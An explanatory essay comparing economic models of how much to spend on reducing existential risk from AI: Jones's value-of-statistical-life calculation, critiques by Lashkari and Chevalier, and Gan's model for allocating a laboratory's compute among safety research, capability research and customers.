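American agencies that write safety rules put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million. This is the sum of what many people would each pay for a small reduction in risk. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The figure doesn't measure what one person would pay to avoid certain death. Economists estimate it from choices such as taking a more dangerous job for extra pay.

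At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth

$$0.01\times\$10{,}000{,}000=\$100{,}000$$

to each person. The whole US economy produces only about $85,000 per person in a year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones applies this reasoning to AI. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to between 5 and 6 percent of yearly output (GDP). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

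The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and money may remove only part of it. If people spend a share $s$ of GDP every year for $T$ years, Jones's formula for the remaining risk is equivalent to

$$\delta(s)=\delta_0\left[(1-\varphi)+\varphi\,(1-\xi)^{sT}\right].$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\varphi$ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and $\xi$ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, $\delta_0$ is 1 percent, $\varphi$ and $\xi$ are one half, and $T$ is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

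| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

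The best amount to spend on lowering the risk is smaller when spending is very effective, because less money is needed, and also when it is very ineffective, because the money is better used elsewhere.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. A planner who doesn't know which case is real has to choose one amount for all of them, so the zeros aren't a reason to spend nothing. If the baseline and a case where spending is useless were equally likely, Jones's formula would give 8.3 percent.

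According to Gilson (2026), 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In a later talk, Jones said that spending about $100 billion would be straightforward to justify. DT Next's *Future-proofing* cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024.

### Counting all ten years of spending

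Jones's percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. After allowing for ageing and discounting, Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption. Removing all of the removable risk is then worth

$$0.5\times0.01\times120=0.6$$

years of income. But 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of income, more than twice the most it could buy. The mismatch arises because the model counts ten years of spending when it works out the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when it works out the cost.

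A formula in the discussion slides of the economist Danial Lashkari gives another way to check this. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, rewrites Jones's condition for the best spending as

$$-\delta'(x)=\frac{1}{\text{value of a statistical life}},$$

where $x$ is spending per person. At $10 million a life, people should stop when another dollar from each of them lowers everyone's risk by less than one in 10 million. In the baseline, even the first dollar lowers it by only about 0.4 in 10 million. The best spending is therefore zero.

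Once the cost covers all ten years, Jones's figures apply to risks ten times as high. The best spending is 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. The median estimates from surveys of AI researchers, if accepted, therefore still justify very large spending. Under the other baseline assumptions, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. At a 1 percent risk, it is worthwhile only if safety spending works much better than the baseline assumes or if future generations are given weight. Jones's modest allowance for future generations triples the value at stake, which is just enough to justify some spending at that risk.

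### Objections to the price

Adding up individual lives may be the wrong way to value the survival of humanity. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly, but compares the price with what governments pay for protection from asteroids. By Chevalier's rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to lower the chance of a fatal impact over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, this is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's figure of $7.5 million for the same calculation. If we used a value this low in Jones's model and counted all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend would be zero even at a 10 percent risk.

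The asteroid figure is what a government has paid, which may be less than its citizens think survival is worth. Chevalier suggests that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also free-ride, because whoever deflects an asteroid protects everyone. AI safety research would also protect everyone, so even a government that accepted Jones's price might wait for another to pay.

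Lashkari questions the probabilities, since survey answers depend on how researchers frame the question, and suggests considering a planner who prepares for the worst plausible probability. Such a planner would spend nothing if the worst case is a high risk that spending can't reduce. Lashkari also doubts that we can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, because many proposed safety measures would slow development. Jones's model treats future income as fixed, so it leaves out any income lost to slower development.

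### A budget of lost services

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes the cost of delay and sets no price on survival. The setting is the takeoff model from Gan's work on risk ceilings, with an 18-month takeoff period and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. At full speed, the laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The regulator then solves

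$$\text{minimise } \Pr(\text{catastrophe})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{lost services}\le B,\quad \text{delay}\le 12\text{ months}.$$

This turns Telser's rule round, limiting the sacrifice and minimising the shortfall probability.

The service budget $B$ is the value of AI services that customers may lose compared with full speed, as a percentage of what they would have received during the takeoff period. Gan's main case sets it at 11.5 percent, or about two months of average services. The value of services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so each further cut hurts customers more than the last. If their share of compute falls from 45 percent to $i$ throughout the takeoff period, they lose

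$$1-\sqrt{i/0.45}$$

of the value. A loss of 11.5 percent corresponds to a share of 35.2 percent. The other 9.8 points go to safety research, whose share rises to 14.8 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

The compute could also come from capability research. Each percentage point taken from it delays the final model by about three days and lowers the total hazard 25 percent more than a point taken from customers does. The delay gives researchers more time to learn before each dangerous level of capability, and this benefit outweighs the added risk from longer exposure at each level. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, the added risk would outweigh the benefit.

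Delaying capability research also hurts customers, who get better models later and wait longer for the compute that the research releases when it is finished. If they could use all of that compute at once, their share would jump from 45 to 95 percent. They would then lose more from a late finish than from giving up some compute to reduce the hazard. If they couldn't use any of it, their share would stay at 45 percent, and slowing capability research would do less harm. The compute for extra safety research should come from customers if their share after the takeoff period is above 63.5 percent, and from capability research if it is below.

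This threshold depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured well. With a service budget of 34.5 percent, it rises above 100 percent, so slowing research loses less value however much of the released compute customers can use. If the value of services rose with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the threshold would be 240 percent even with the smaller budget. If it rose with the three-quarters power, the threshold would be 43 percent, and the loss should fall on customers even if they could use none of the released compute.

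The answer also changes if capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute at the start, because slowing it causes less delay in that case. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. By that figure, the compute for lowering risk should come from capability research. But the figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

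### Spending early

In Gan's main case, the timing of safety compute matters more than its source. A constant safety share leaves a 57.7 percent risk. If the laboratory instead gives safety research 25.8 percent of its compute until models are 30 percent of the way to the final capability, then returns to 5 percent, the risk falls to 52.1 percent for the same total loss of value to customers. A schedule with twelve stages lowers it to 51.0 percent. The best schedule Gan tested that could also slow capability research did less than one percentage point better.

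Early safety research protects against all the hazard that follows, and customers give up less for it because early models are weaker and the laboratory has fewer chips. More capable AI might make later safety research more productive, but productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff period before it could justify raising the ratio of safety compute to customer compute over time. The case for starting early is weaker if safety research benefits from the growing number of chips, or if much of the danger comes after the takeoff period.

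If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same schedule lowers it to 14 percent. The best way to divide the compute doesn't change, because every hazard shrinks in the same proportion. So a regulator with a fixed budget can decide how to use it before people agree on how large the danger is, although they still have to agree on how it rises with capability.

### Minimax regret

The regulator may have to choose a rule before knowing how productive safety research is. One method for doing this without probabilities is minimax regret. For each rule, the regulator finds the largest regret (again measured against the best choice with full knowledge) across all the possibilities, then picks the rule for which this is smallest. The table gives an invented example with three ways of using the same service budget:

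| Source of safety compute | Risk if safety research is productive | Risk if it is unproductive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 40% | 80% | 8 points |
| Half from each | 44% | 74% | 4 points |
| Customers | 50% | 72% | 10 points |

Taking compute from capability research is best if safety research is productive, but 8 points worse than taking it from customers if it isn't. Taking half from each is never more than 4 points worse than the best choice, so it is the minimax-regret choice. A regulator who looked only at the highest possible risk would take the compute from customers. One who minimised the average risk would take half from each only if the chance that safety research is productive were between 25 and 60 percent.

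Minimax regret has a serious flaw, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose a fourth rule would give a risk of 30 percent if safety research is productive and 95 percent if it isn't. Its largest regret is 23 points, so the regulator rejects it. But adding it raises the regret of dividing the burden to 14 points and the regret of slowing research to only 10, so the regulator now prefers to slow research.

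Gan applies the method to 13 versions of the model, using rules with constant shares of compute. With the 11.5 percent budget, the chosen rule takes all the extra compute from customers if they can use what research later releases. Its regret is zero in the ten versions where safety research doesn't also improve capabilities. In the other three, it does, so progress is faster and customers lose less than expected. A regulator who knew this could have fit more safety research within the budget, so the rule's regret is as high as 5.9 points.

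The risk can remain high even when the regret is small. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the chosen rule has no regret but lowers the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. No rule with constant shares could do much better within the budget.

### Converting a budget into a price

Jones's model requires a value for survival and Gan's requires a budget, and both must be set from outside the models. But each budget implies a value for survival. If a regulator refuses to give up another 1 percent of takeoff-period services to lower the risk by 1 percentage point, avoiding a certain catastrophe must be worth less to it than 100 percent of those services.

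The table applies this to the best schedules Gan found for the case where customers can use all the released compute. The risks for larger budgets in the 25 percent case come from scaling Gan's hazards. The price is the value of survival, in multiples of takeoff-period services, at which moving up from the previous budget becomes worthwhile.

| Service budget | Risk, starting from 75% | Price | Risk, starting from 25% | Price |
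|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 0.5 | 13.8% | 1.0 |
| 34.5% | 33.9% | 1.3 | 8.2% | 4.2 |
| 69.1% | 21.1% | 2.7 | 4.8% | 10 |

The losses needed to justify these budgets are all low. In Gan's model, five years of services at full speed are worth 31 times those of the takeoff period, because compute grows so quickly. If a catastrophe only ended AI services for five years, the largest of the three budgets would be worthwhile in both cases. Stopping at 11.5 percent would leave the risk about 30 percentage points higher in the first case and 9 points higher in the second. With a starting risk of 5 percent, the last increase in the budget would be worthwhile only if a catastrophe destroyed about 53 times the value of the takeoff period's services, so five years of lost services alone wouldn't justify it.

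Converting in the other direction requires a dollar value for the services, which Gan measures with an index. Suppose takeoff-period services are worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, survival is worth 3,400 times as much as those services, and an expected-utility maximiser would also choose the largest budget.

The two models differ most in what they assume safety research can achieve. In Jones's baseline, devoting a year of GDP to it lowers risk by a quarter of a percentage point. In Gan's, devoting two months of AI services to it lowers a 75 percent risk by 24 percentage points. Two planners who agreed on the value of survival but used different models would therefore choose to spend very different amounts.

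A budget can also be too large. The regulator spends all of it as long as each bit lowers the risk, however slightly. If safety research were a quarter as productive, customers would give up 11.5 percent of their services to lower the risk by 1.1 points. That might still be worth it to avoid extinction, but the method doesn't include a test of whether it is. An expected-utility maximiser would stop spending when the loss of services outweighed the reduction in risk, provided that the estimates of both were sound.

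The period over which the regulator measures services also matters. The 11.5 percent budget is less than 0.4 percent of five-year services, so a law that set the budget at 11.5 percent of five-year services would let customers lose 31 times as much.

Gan's results share the weaknesses of the takeoff model, including its assumed hazards and its single laboratory with no rivals that respond. In most versions, the danger also ends when the takeoff period does. In the version where the danger continues undiminished, the chosen rule still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

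Enforcing the budget would require auditors to distinguish between safety research, capability research and customer service. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, but it based this estimate on approximate labels for a single week.
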